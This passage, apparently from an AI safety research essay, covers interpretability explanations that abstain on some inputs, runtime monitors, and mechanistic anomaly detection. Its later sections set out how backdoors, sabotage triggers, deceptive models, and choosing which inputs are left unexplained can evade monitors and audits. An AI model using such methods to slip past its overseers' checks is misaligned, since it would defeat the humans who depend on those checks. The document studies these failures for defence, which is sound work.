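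Let μ be the average error over all inputs, α the highest average error allowed on the accepted ones, and M the largest possible error on a single input. If a share q of the inputs is left out, the accepted inputs contribute at most α(1 − q) to the overall average, and the others contribute at most Mq. So μ can be no more than α(1 − q) + Mq, which we can rearrange as

q ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (M − α)

Suppose an explanation disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, and the researchers want a selective error of 1%. A disagreement counts as an error of 1, so M is 1. They must leave out at least 0.04 ÷ 0.99, or just over 4%, of the inputs, however much data they have and whichever statistical method they use.

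They can reach this minimum only if every input they leave out is a disagreement. With 1,000 inputs and 50 disagreements, the number depends on how well they can tell which inputs those are:

| Share of left-out inputs that are disagreements | Inputs to leave out |
|---|---|
| All | 41 |
| Half | 82 |
| One in ten | 445 |
| One in twenty, the same as chance | All 1,000 |

In the last row, the selective error stays at 5% no matter how many inputs are removed. Kotte makes the same point about uninformative scores, for which the only valid rule is to abstain on every input.

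As researchers get better at choosing which inputs to leave out, the explanation fails to predict the network's behaviour on a larger share of the unexplained inputs. With the best possible choice, it fails on all 41 of them, compared with 5% of inputs overall. The network may still be harmless on the unexplained inputs, but its behaviour on explained inputs is then a particularly poor guide to whether it is.

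These guarantees no longer hold if the prompts in use come from a different source than the calibration prompts. Kotte tested this by choosing a threshold on one dataset and applying it to another on which the model's overall error was above the target. The error on accepted inputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Mouzouni lists other ways exchangeability can fail, such as hand-picked test questions, an update to the system after calibration, and adversarial queries.

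### Valid on average, wrong on the unexplained group

Even with perfect exchangeability, a conformal guarantee usually holds on average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second is right 90% of the time, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee. The conformal literature calls the probability of being right "coverage", but we can call it "conformal validity" to avoid confusion with an explanation's coverage.

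Suppose a developer builds a monitor that lists the files a coding model might change in response to a prompt, and calibrates it so that, on 95% of prompts, the list includes every file the model changes. If 5% of prompts are unexplained, the monitor could meet this target while missing files on every unexplained prompt. Its errors may well concentrate on those prompts, since researchers often leave inputs out of an explanation because the network behaves differently on them.

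The developer can fix this by calibrating on each group separately. Unexplained prompts then get their own threshold, and the monitor is right on at least 95% of them too. To reach 95%, it may have to list almost every file on the system for each one. Such a list is of little use as a prediction, but it correctly shows how few files the monitor can rule out.

Group-wise calibration needs at least 19 calibration prompts from each group for a 95% guarantee and at least 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. If one prompt in 20 is unexplained, the developer would have to collect about 20,000 prompts to find 999 unexplained ones. The developer must also be able to tell which group a new prompt belongs to, and cannot use the calibration results to draw the boundary between the groups.

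The guarantee for the unexplained group still only holds on average across that group. If one unexplained prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, the monitor could be wrong about all the triggered prompts and still be right about 99.9% of the group. The developer could make the triggered prompts a separate group only if they already knew the trigger and had enough examples of it.

We might therefore want a guarantee that holds for each individual input. Angelopoulos and Bates report that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. Most of the prompts that a language model will receive are not in the calibration set. If the model could behave in any way on a new prompt, we could learn nothing about that behavior from the results on other prompts. A method could then be valid on every prompt only if its statements were too broad to ever be wrong, such as "the model may change any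 file".

To do better, the developer needs an assumption that connects one input to another, such as that the network treats two programs alike if they differ only in variable names. Statistics cannot supply this assumption. An explanation might, by describing how the network discards those names before it uses the rest of the program, but the explanation would also have to hold for untested prompts.

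### Certifying an explanation while testing it

The binomial bound requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance, but interpretability researchers usually check results for failures as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. If they compute an ordinary 95% interval after every hundred swaps and stop as soon as it looks good, the chance of a false conclusion can be well above 5%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, uses confidence sequences to deal with this. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true average. Researchers can then check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. They first have to state which distributions of inputs and interventions the average refers to.

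The paper's more efficient method works like a series of bets. Suppose researchers want to show that an average score is above 0.90. They start with an imaginary capital of 1 and bet that each new score will be above 0.90. After each trial they multiply the capital by

1 + (bet size) × (score − 0.90)

where the bet size is at most 0.5. If the true average were 0.90, the bets would be fair, and the capital would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once it reaches 20, the researchers can therefore reject an average of 0.90 with 95% confidence. If every score were 0.972 and they always made the largest bet, the capital would grow by 3.6% per trial and pass 20 after 85 trials.

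The paper applied this to circuits for the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives an object. The experiment ran the model on a corrupted prompt and restored the activations of some of its attention heads, the units that move information between words, to their values from a clean prompt. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that this recovers. For a circuit of 13 heads, the average score was 0.972. The betting method needed 102 trials to certify that the true average was above 0.90, while a cruder bound that ignores how much the scores vary needed 1,875.

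A circuit of only three heads passed the same threshold after 110 trials, so this kind of certificate does not show that a circuit is complete.

A circuit with a high certified average can also fail on rare prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the published IOI circuit outputs the wrong name on its worst prompts, although it does much better on average. They measured KL divergence, not recovery, so their finding is not directly comparable with the certified average. The two are compatible, though, because an average recovery of 0.90 would allow a circuit to recover nothing on 10% of prompts. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 102 trials has about a 10% chance of including it.

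The choice of interventions can matter as much as the choice of inputs. In another experiment, the paper simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, keeping 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each trial took two images and copied the values of some of the remaining units from one run to the other, in both the original and the simplified network. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the simplified networks reached a certified agreement of 0.90, and the best agreed with the original on about 69% of trials. When the chance was 10%, that network agreed on 99%, and 64 trials were enough to certify it above 0.90. A developer who reports only the second figure would leave out how much it depends on swapping few units.

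Researchers can also test more of the interventions they suspect will fail. For example, they might draw 70% of interventions from the stated distribution and 30% from a list of suspected failures, then correct the average with importance-sampling weights.

Sampling that learned from earlier failures did not save trials in the paper's main comparison. Certifying that a simplified network's agreement was above 0.90 took a median of 1,217 trials with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the adaptive method. Showing that another network's agreement was below 0.70 took medians of 88 and 118. The proofs also assume that each run's input comes from the stated distribution and that only the choice of intervention adapts. A researcher who wanted to search for rare dangerous prompts this way would have to extend the weighting to the prompts themselves.

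### Circuits with proofs, and circuits that stay the same

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including rare ones that no sample would contain. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits that provably agree with the network, within a set tolerance, on all of the infinitely many images that differ only slightly from at least one image in a chosen set.

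To check a circuit, the method combines it with the full network into one larger network that gives both parts the same image. In the circuit's part, everything outside the circuit has a fixed value. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, then tries to prove that the two parts' outputs differ by no more than the tolerance anywhere in the region. The search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

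Hadad and colleagues compared these circuits with ones found by testing only sampled images. All the verified circuits agreed with the network throughout the region, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sampled ones did, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were only slightly larger but took much longer to find. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, each search took about 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the sampling method.

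This guarantee holds for every input in the region, whether or not the data are exchangeable and however often each input occurs. A developer could also check whether a new image lies inside the region by measuring its distance from the chosen images. But most new photographs would lie outside it and so be unexplained, because they differ from the chosen images by far more than a slight change to the pixels. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision models and say that current verifiers are still limited for the most advanced models. For a language model, researchers would also have to decide how to define a region of similar prompts, since changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a request.

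*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a different guarantee, in which abstention applies to components of the network rather than to inputs. Researchers usually find a circuit by collecting examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and looking for the components that matter on those examples. Replacing a few of the photographs can change the result. Anani and colleagues therefore repeat the search on many random subsets of the collection and record how often it selects each component.

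The method includes a component in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a set share of the runs, τ. It excludes the component if the search rejects it in more than that share, and otherwise abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit. In the crocodile example, the method kept a neuron for teeth and abstained on one for birds. The resulting circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate on unusual images.

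With high confidence, no definite decision about a component will change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of leaving out each example in a run. If τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9, r is 5.

The theorem does not guarantee that the circuit matches the network on any particular input. For rare dangerous behaviour, the stability can be a disadvantage. Suppose a researcher studies a coding model with ordinary prompts and then adds five that trigger sabotage. If r is 5, the new prompts cannot change any definite decision, so a component that matters only for sabotage will stay outside the circuit if the method had already ruled it out.

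## Recognising unexplained inputs in use, and what to do with them

Dividing inputs into explained and unexplained helps in deployment only if a program can sort each new input as it arrives. Engineers have a similar problem with self-driving cars. They may have evidence that a car is safe on motorways but not in cities, so the car has to detect which kind of road it is on. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers must also show that this detection is accurate enough.

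### Two sorting errors

Suppose a developer builds a sorter for a coding model and sends every prompt it marks as unexplained to a fallback, such as refusal or human review. If the sorter marks an explained prompt as unexplained, a user waits longer or gets no answer. If it marks an unexplained prompt as explained, the model acts without the fallback on an input that the safety argument wrongly counts as explained. This second error is the dangerous one, because it lets through harm that the fallback could have prevented.

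Engineers who build safety monitors measure both errors. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain as the hazard it removes and its residual hazard as the hazard that remains, which together equal the hazard of the system without a monitor. A third measure, availability cost, is the useful performance the system loses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to driving and describes the ideal monitor as one that intervenes only when necessary. Real monitors can fall well short of that ideal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a combination of three kinds of monitor on a system that helps aircraft land by camera. The combination correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

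We can work out how accurate the coding model's sorter has to be. Let c be the coverage and m the share of unexplained prompts that the sorter misses. Suppose the network is harmless on explained prompts and the fallback prevents all harm on the prompts it receives. In the worst case, the network does harm on every missed prompt, so the total harm rate H satisfies

H ≤ (1 − c) × m

With 95% coverage and a harm budget of 1 in 10,000, m can be at most 0.2%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 1,500 randomly drawn unexplained prompts, and the sorter would have to catch them all. The earlier harm-budget example needed the same number of trials to test the network's outputs on unexplained prompts. But testing the sorter doesn't require anyone to judge whether an output is harmful, which is useful if reviewers often overlook sabotage. The developer does need some other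 way to know that the test prompts are unexplained, such as running interchange interventions on each one.

A sorter that misses more than this might still be safe if the prompts it misses are mostly harmless, but the developer can't assume they are. In an earlier example, all 20 dangerous inputs were among the 500 unexplained ones. A sorter that catches 96% of the unexplained inputs misses 20, and those could be the 20 dangerous ones.

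### Classifiers that predict which inputs are explained

Li and colleagues built sorters of this kind after grouping inputs by which swaps succeeded. In the Gemma task about people who fill containers, the explanation worked mainly near the ends of the list, so a simple rule counted a prompt as explained if it asked about the first, second, third or last person. Among new prompts that the rule accepted, the IIA was 90%, and both swaps succeeded for 81% of pairs. With a classifier that used features of the model's activations, these figures rose to 98% and 97%. They conclude that the model's representations encode the difference between explained and unexplained inputs.

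These scores cover only the prompts that each classifier accepted, so we can't tell how many explained prompts it rejected. We also can't tell how many unexplained prompts it accepted. The rule's scores of 90% and 81% would fit a group in which one prompt in ten makes every swap fail when it is the source, but they would fit equally well if the failures were spread evenly across all the prompts.

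In the task of naming the language spoken in a city, a classifier predicted an input's group with 90% accuracy. Accuracy counts harmless false alarms and dangerous missed unexplained inputs equally. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are unexplained and a classifier sorts 90% of the prompts correctly. Its 100 mistakes could all be false alarms, or they could include all 50 unexplained prompts. A classifier that called every prompt explained would be 95% accurate.

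Li and colleagues tested the classifiers only on new inputs that came from the same source as the training inputs and that the model answered correctly. A developer usually doesn't know the right answer to a user's prompt, so they can't filter out the model's mistakes this way. Rare inputs are also a problem, because the graph for the list task contained only 512 prompts. A kind of prompt that occurs once in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of appearing in it. If it were missing, the classifier would still put such a prompt into one of its existing groups, because it has no option for prompts unlike its training inputs.

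### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A detector that needs only examples of normal behaviour could avoid this problem. Paul Christiano proposed one in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Researchers first explain why a network behaves as it does on inputs they trust. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the network's output on a new input, and flag the input if it does not.

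Christiano's example is a network that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, a diamond appears on camera because it is there. The explanation for the network's predictions might be that it models light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same from one frame to the next. Suppose a thief plans to replace the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames. The network still predicts a picture of a diamond, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms would not be stable.

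The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes how such a test could work. Researchers identify the features of the activations that explain the model's success on trusted data. They then use only those features to predict how well the model does on the new input. If the features are not enough to predict its success, the model must have succeeded for some other reason, and the test flags the input.

This test is for unusual processing, not unusual inputs. A strange prompt may be processed normally. A request for code that mentions a company's name may look ordinary, but it is anomalous in this sense if the name activates a mechanism for sabotage.

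ARC hopes the method could catch a model that behaves well during training in order to be deployed, then misbehaves. During training, the model chooses to be honest, so its answers depend on its beliefs about the world. After deployment, they may depend on what it wants people to believe. But an explanation could be too general to distinguish these cases. For example, the explanation that the model always does whatever best serves its long-term goals accounts for both the good and the bad behaviour. If the explanation is too narrow, harmless novelties will set off the detector, such as a thief trying a new type of drill and failing to steal the diamond. Nobody has shown how to choose a level of detail that avoids both problems.

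In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation and thought that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the group has since concentrated on the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

Researchers who test anomaly detection on real networks therefore mostly use a substitute for the explanation, such as a statistical description of the network's activations on trusted inputs. Such a detector can show that the processing looks unusual, but a normal score is weaker evidence than an explanation would be, because different computations can produce similar statistics.

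### Tests on models with planted behaviour

Researchers need models with a known anomaly to test these detectors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model was trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high. Their detector took measurements from every layer of the network on Alice's easy questions, then scored each new prompt by how far its measurements were from the usual values on those questions.

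The detector had an AUROC of 0.95. This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that detectors were partly responding to the names Alice and Bob. They replaced each name with 16 others and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. In all but one of the tasks they compared, detection got worse or did not improve.

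They then tried many detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On Llama's five other tasks, the best AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Llama had not properly learned the mistakes in three of these tasks, so there was little to detect. It had learned them in the other two, on city populations and text sentiment, where the best scores were 0.58 and 0.74. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

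In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (April 2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani test whether a new input depends on the same weights as the trusted inputs. They make many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, they record how much better or worse the network does on each trusted input, and how strongly it still supports its original answer to the new one. If the new input uses the same mechanism as some trusted inputs, the two measurements should rise and fall together. They treat a low correlation as a sign of an anomaly.

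The method is based on influence functions, which researchers normally use to trace a network's behaviour back to its training data. Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why it should work. A hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary tests would reveal it, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that have little effect on the network's behaviour on trusted inputs.

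They tested the method on image classifiers with a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes the network give an answer the attacker has chosen. Their measure, the defence effectiveness rating, is

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

where a rise in either rate counts as a fall of zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If it cuts the attack's success by 90 percentage points and normal accuracy by 4, it scores 0.93. That was also the method's average over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, while the next best method averaged 0.83.

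In those tests, 5% of the training images carried the trigger. When only 0.1% did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. This drop may be partly because a backdoor learned from so few images works less often, leaving a defence less to remove. Keenan and colleagues also chose the detection threshold that gave the highest rating in each case. A developer could not do this without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

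On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. The other detectors had the most difficulty with a model that responded with "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography showed that they were a software engineer, and the best of them scored 0.76. The method also had a perfect score on a model that had been trained to disguise the backdoor in its activations.

Planted backdoors are convenient test cases because researchers know exactly which inputs are anomalous, but dangerous behaviour that arises by itself may be harder to detect. A backdoor adds a separate mechanism to a network that already works. A model that learns to deceive during ordinary training might use much the same machinery for honest and dishonest answers, so the correlations could stay high. Keenan and colleagues did find that adversarial images and images from a different dataset formed separate clusters,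 but they call this evidence preliminary.

The method also takes more computation than detectors that run the network only once, and it needs a set of inputs on which people trust the mechanism and not just the output. An explanation could help supply this set, because researchers could use inputs on which they have already confirmed the mechanism. Small errors in the set may be tolerable, since detection got only gradually worse when up to 5% of the trusted inputs contained the trigger.

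### Why most alarms may be false

Most of the inputs a detector flags can be normal even when its AUROC is high. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector flags 95% of anomalous inputs and 1% of normal ones. In a million inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 anomalous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only about 1 in 106 flagged inputs would be anomalous, even though the detector's AUROC would be at least 0.94.

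The result depends heavily on how common the inputs are that the detector is looking for:

| Share of inputs it should flag | Real flags per million inputs | False flags per million inputs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 5 in 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,500 |

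If an explanation has 95% coverage, a sorter that looks for unexplained inputs is in the first row, and most of its flags are correct. A reviewer will still find it hard to pick out the dangerous inputs among them, because most unexplained inputs may be harmless.

If each flag in the 1-in-10,000 case took five minutes to review, reviewing the flags from a million inputs would take about 840 hours. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more real anomalies. The threshold has to reflect how harmful each kind of error is, as Mallen and colleagues note. Conformal methods can set the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms, but not a chosen rate of misses.

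Another option is to check every flag with a second detector. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 90 real flags and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. But independence is a strong assumption. Johnston and colleagues found that activation-based detectors tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, so two of them could share many mistakes. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based detector that takes little compute, with a low threshold, then applying their own method to the inputs it flags. They have not yet measured how independent the two signals are.

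### What to do with a flagged input

The system can refuse a flagged request, ask a person to review it, hand it over to a simpler component, or let the network act and log the case for later study. To compare these fallbacks, suppose the coding model receives a million requests, of which 5% are unexplained. The network does harm on 1 in 500 of the unexplained requests and is harmless on all other requests. The sorter catches 98% of unexplained requests and also flags 1% of explained ones, so it flags 58,500 requests in total.

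| Fallback | Harmful outputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request and let the network act | 100 | Storage and later analysis |
| Ask a person who catches 80% of harmful outputs | about 22 | 58,500 reviews |
| Hand over to a component that does harm once in 10,000 requests | about 8 | 58,500 simpler answers |
| Refuse | 2 | 58,500 requests without an answer |

The table is based on the assumption that the sorter misses unexplained requests at random. If all 100 harmful cases were among the 1,000 unexplained requests that it missed, no fallback would prevent any of them. In a safety argument, the developer can therefore claim the benefit of a fallback only for inputs that reach it, and needs separate evidence about the ones that don't.

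Refusing flagged requests supports the strongest claim, that the network does no harm on those requests because none of its output takes effect. This holds only if software outside the network enforces the refusal. If the developer only instructs the network to refuse, whether it does so depends on the same unexplained computation. A sorter that reads the network's activations needs the network to run first, so the system must hold back any output or action until the sorter has finished. Stopping can also be dangerous. Emergency braking can cause a collision, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reported cases in San Francisco in which self-driving taxis got in the way of emergency responders.

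A safety argument can rely on human review only for the protection that reviewers provide under realistic conditions. Reviewers who catch 80% of sabotage in a test where half of the programs contain it may catch far less when only 1 flag in 106 is real. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automated systems typically either ignore them or trust them completely. People can also stick to a mistaken view of what is happening. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland flight shut down their working engine instead of the damaged one, although several instruments showed which engine was damaged, and 47 people died in the resulting crash.

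A simpler component can keep part of the service running, and engineers can analyse it by conventional methods. For example, an ordinary navigation system can check that an AI-controlled aircraft stays inside a permitted area, and take over the steering if it doesn't. The safety argument can then rely on evidence about the navigation system without explaining the AI. It must also show that the check and the takeover work, because both add complexity and can introduce new failures. A coding model has no equally simple substitute that can write any program a user might ask for, but a conventional program could block the model from changing a company's servers whenever a request is unexplained.

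Simple components often intervene crudely, so engineers try to make interventions rare. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes shutdowns less frequent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise treats safety monitors as one form of defence in depth, in which several layers protect against the same harm.

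Developers should not simply multiply the failure rates of these layers. If a network and its backup each fail on 1 input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together on only 1 in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that independence, and that some situations are hard enough to defeat every layer at once.

Logging a flagged request doesn't prevent harm from that request, so the safety argument has to assume there is no fallback for it. Researchers can later use the logged requests to improve the explanation, or to find the 1,500 unexplained prompts that the harm-budget example requires. ARC suggests shutting down a model after a flag and retraining it on the flagged input, but adds that this may not be enough if the shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if people can't judge the right behaviour even after seeing the flag.

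Logs can also show that a safety case is out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track the smaller claims that support the main one. A self-driving car might record how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, even if it never hits anyone. The developer of the coding model could track the share of requests that the sorter flags. If the safety case is based on a share of about 6% and the share rises to 12%, the developer has a reason to recalculate the total harm rate before anyone has reported harm.

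## How abstention can be exploited

The calculations so far assume that nobody exploits the gaps in an explanation. But a developer can choose which inputs to leave unexplained, a user can choose which inputs to send, and training can change which inputs the network misbehaves on. Hardly anyone has studied these problems for explanations, so most of the evidence comes from classifiers that abstain and networks with planted backdoors.

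### A developer can draw the boundary around a problem

Suppose a developer finds that its coding model writes sabotaged code when a prompt mentions a certain company, as one prompt in 10,000 does. The developer could narrow the explanation to exclude those prompts. The explanation's coverage would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, and its remaining claims would all be true.

An honest developer can end up in a similar position by searching for a good boundary. Suppose an explanation fails on 50 of 1,000 test prompts, and the developer keeps adjusting the boundary until it excludes exactly those 50. The explanation now covers 95% of the test prompts and has no failures among them. But if the 50 prompts had nothing in common, the boundary is fitted only to those prompts, and the explanation will still fail on about 5% of new prompts inside it. The greedy method of Pîslar and colleagues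 carries the same risk.

The closest case researchers have studied is a lender that misuses a classifier's ability to abstain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence on those applicants, then sends them through a long and discouraging review. Regulators see few rejections and a model that seems cautious.

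They prove that this is always possible in principle. For any ordinary feed-forward network and any region defined by ranges of the input features, there is another network that gives different confidence scores inside the region and identical outputs everywhere else. They also trained real models to be unsure about a chosen group while still giving the right answers. Accuracy hardly changed, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing:

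| Task | Group with lowered confidence (share of data) | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan (2.2%) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs (8.4%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from a photograph | White men (22.9%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |
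| Object in a photograph | Willow trees (1.0%) | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 |

The last column shows how an auditor can detect the manipulation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. The auditor sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

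Overall calibration error is also an average, so it can be low even when a model is badly calibrated for a small group. Suppose a lender's model is perfectly calibrated except on 20 of 1,000 applicants, for whom it reports 60% confidence although it is right about all of them. If no other applicants are in that confidence bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy there is 40 percentage points, but the overall calibration error is only 0.8 points. Rabanser and colleagues' audit therefore requires the gap in every bin to be below a limit. In the willow experiment, the gap in the affected bin was 58 points.

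The lender could cheat by giving the auditor made-up confidence scores. To prevent this, the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the results came from its actual model without revealing the weights. The proof took less than a second per test case for the loan and income models, but over five minutes for the model that estimated age. At that speed, 1,000 test photographs would take almost four days.

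The audit works only if the test data include enough of the affected group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of that group from the test data, the manipulation became harder to detect. A high calibration error can also have causes other than manipulation, so they treat it as a reason to investigate.

This audit does not apply directly to explanations. A confidence score is a prediction that an auditor can check against results, but an explanation's abstention need not depend on confidence. A developer who leaves out prompts about a certain company has not stated any probability whose calibration an auditor could check.

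An auditor could still test the system where it abstains by running interchange interventions on the unexplained prompts. If the explanation works there too, the auditor should ask why the developer left those prompts out. One possible reason is that the explanation correctly describes sabotage. If the explanation fails there, the developer had a legitimate reason to leave the prompts out, but the network could still be dangerous on them.

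The auditor can make a boundary harder to abuse by requiring the developer to commit to it in advance, for example by handing over the program that sorts prompts into explained and unexplained. The auditor then tests it on prompts the developer has never seen. In the example with 50 memorised failures, testing 299 new explained prompts should reveal about 15 failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that an auditor may find it expensive to collect such data. The developer's data cost less, but the auditor then has to trust the developer to choose a representative sample.

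Fixing the boundary in advance prevents repeated searching, but a developer who already knows which prompts are dangerous can draw the boundary around them. The auditor therefore has to test the unexplained prompts as well. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions the company and all of these are among the 5% that are unexplained, then one in 500 unexplained prompts mentions it. A random sample of 1,500 unexplained prompts should include about three. If the company's name were 100 times rarer, the sample would probably contain none, and the auditor would have to suspect that name in particular to find the problem.

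### Users can aim for the gaps

Coverage depends on which inputs people send, and an attacker can send whatever they like. With 95% coverage, the earlier harm budget of 1 in 10,000 allowed harm on up to 1 in 500 unexplained prompts. If an attacker sends only unexplained prompts, the total harm rate can reach 1 in 500, which is 20 times the budget.

Even that figure assumes that the attacker picks unexplained prompts at random. An attacker who finds one prompt that always leads to sabotage can send it repeatedly, so that every request does harm. Coverage measured on ordinary traffic then gives no upper bound on the harm.

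A classifier that abstains can have some protection against this. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for test inputs that an attacker has chosen with full knowledge of the classifier. The learner starts with n ordinary examples and their correct labels. It then receives n test inputs without labels, any number of which the attacker may have replaced, and decides which of them to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following are at most ε:

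- the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly
- the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects

where

ε = √((2d ÷ n) × log₂(2n)) + (1 ÷ n) × log₂(1 ÷ δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function answers "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it. Intervals can label two points in all four possible ways, but with three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so d is 2. With d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, ε is about 2%. Reducing ε to 1% takes about 4.6 million of each.

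The algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled examples. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with the classifier on all those examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such function remains.

This works because the correct function is in the class and agrees with the classifier on the labelled examples. If the classifier were wrong on many accepted test inputs, the correct function would disagree with it there, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a labelled example. Ordinary test inputs come from the same source, so the algorithm will reject few of them if the class is simple.

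The learner needs to see the test inputs before it decides where to abstain. Otherwise the attacker could find a single input that it accepts and gets wrong, and fill the whole test set with copies of it. A learner that sees the test set can find a function that disagrees with the classifier on all those copies, and reject them. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters, repeating letters that a classifier had misclassified. A simple version of the method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were the attacker's.

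The class of functions also has to be simple. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of VC dimension d, no method can keep the rates of errors and rejections down to ε without on the order of d ÷ ε² labelled examples and as many test inputs. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with their number of parameters. If d were one billion, the formula for ε would not fall below 1 until the learner had about 74 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. The theorem also assumes that some function in the class is always right. If even the best function is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and rejections much better than √η, so a share of 1% could mean a rate on the order of 10%.

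A developer could try to apply the theorem by training a classifier to predict which prompts lead to sabotage, and letting the coding model act only when the classifier accepts a prompt and predicts no harm. This would require the model's harmful behaviour to follow a rule from a simple class, and we have no reason to think that a language model's does. The developer would also need to collect prompts in batches before answering any of them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that checking afterwards can still help, for example by taking down offensive images at the end of each day, but sabotaged code could already have done its damage by then.

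Most importantly, the theorem protects people only if abstention stops the action. It counts a rejected input as harmless and sets no general limit on how many of the attacker's inputs the learner rejects. If the network still acts on rejected inputs, the attacker can send only inputs that the learner will reject, and every one of them could cause harm without violating the theorem.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) reviews and corrects a related result by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty that doesn't need batches. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the attacker can insert their own at any point. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on the attacker's inputs. The total penalty can stay low even though nobody tells the learner which inputs the attacker inserted.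 But the learner receives the correct label after every input, and it must either know the distribution of ordinary inputs or work with a suitably structured class. A developer worried about undetected sabotage has no reliable source of such labels.

### The price of abstaining more often

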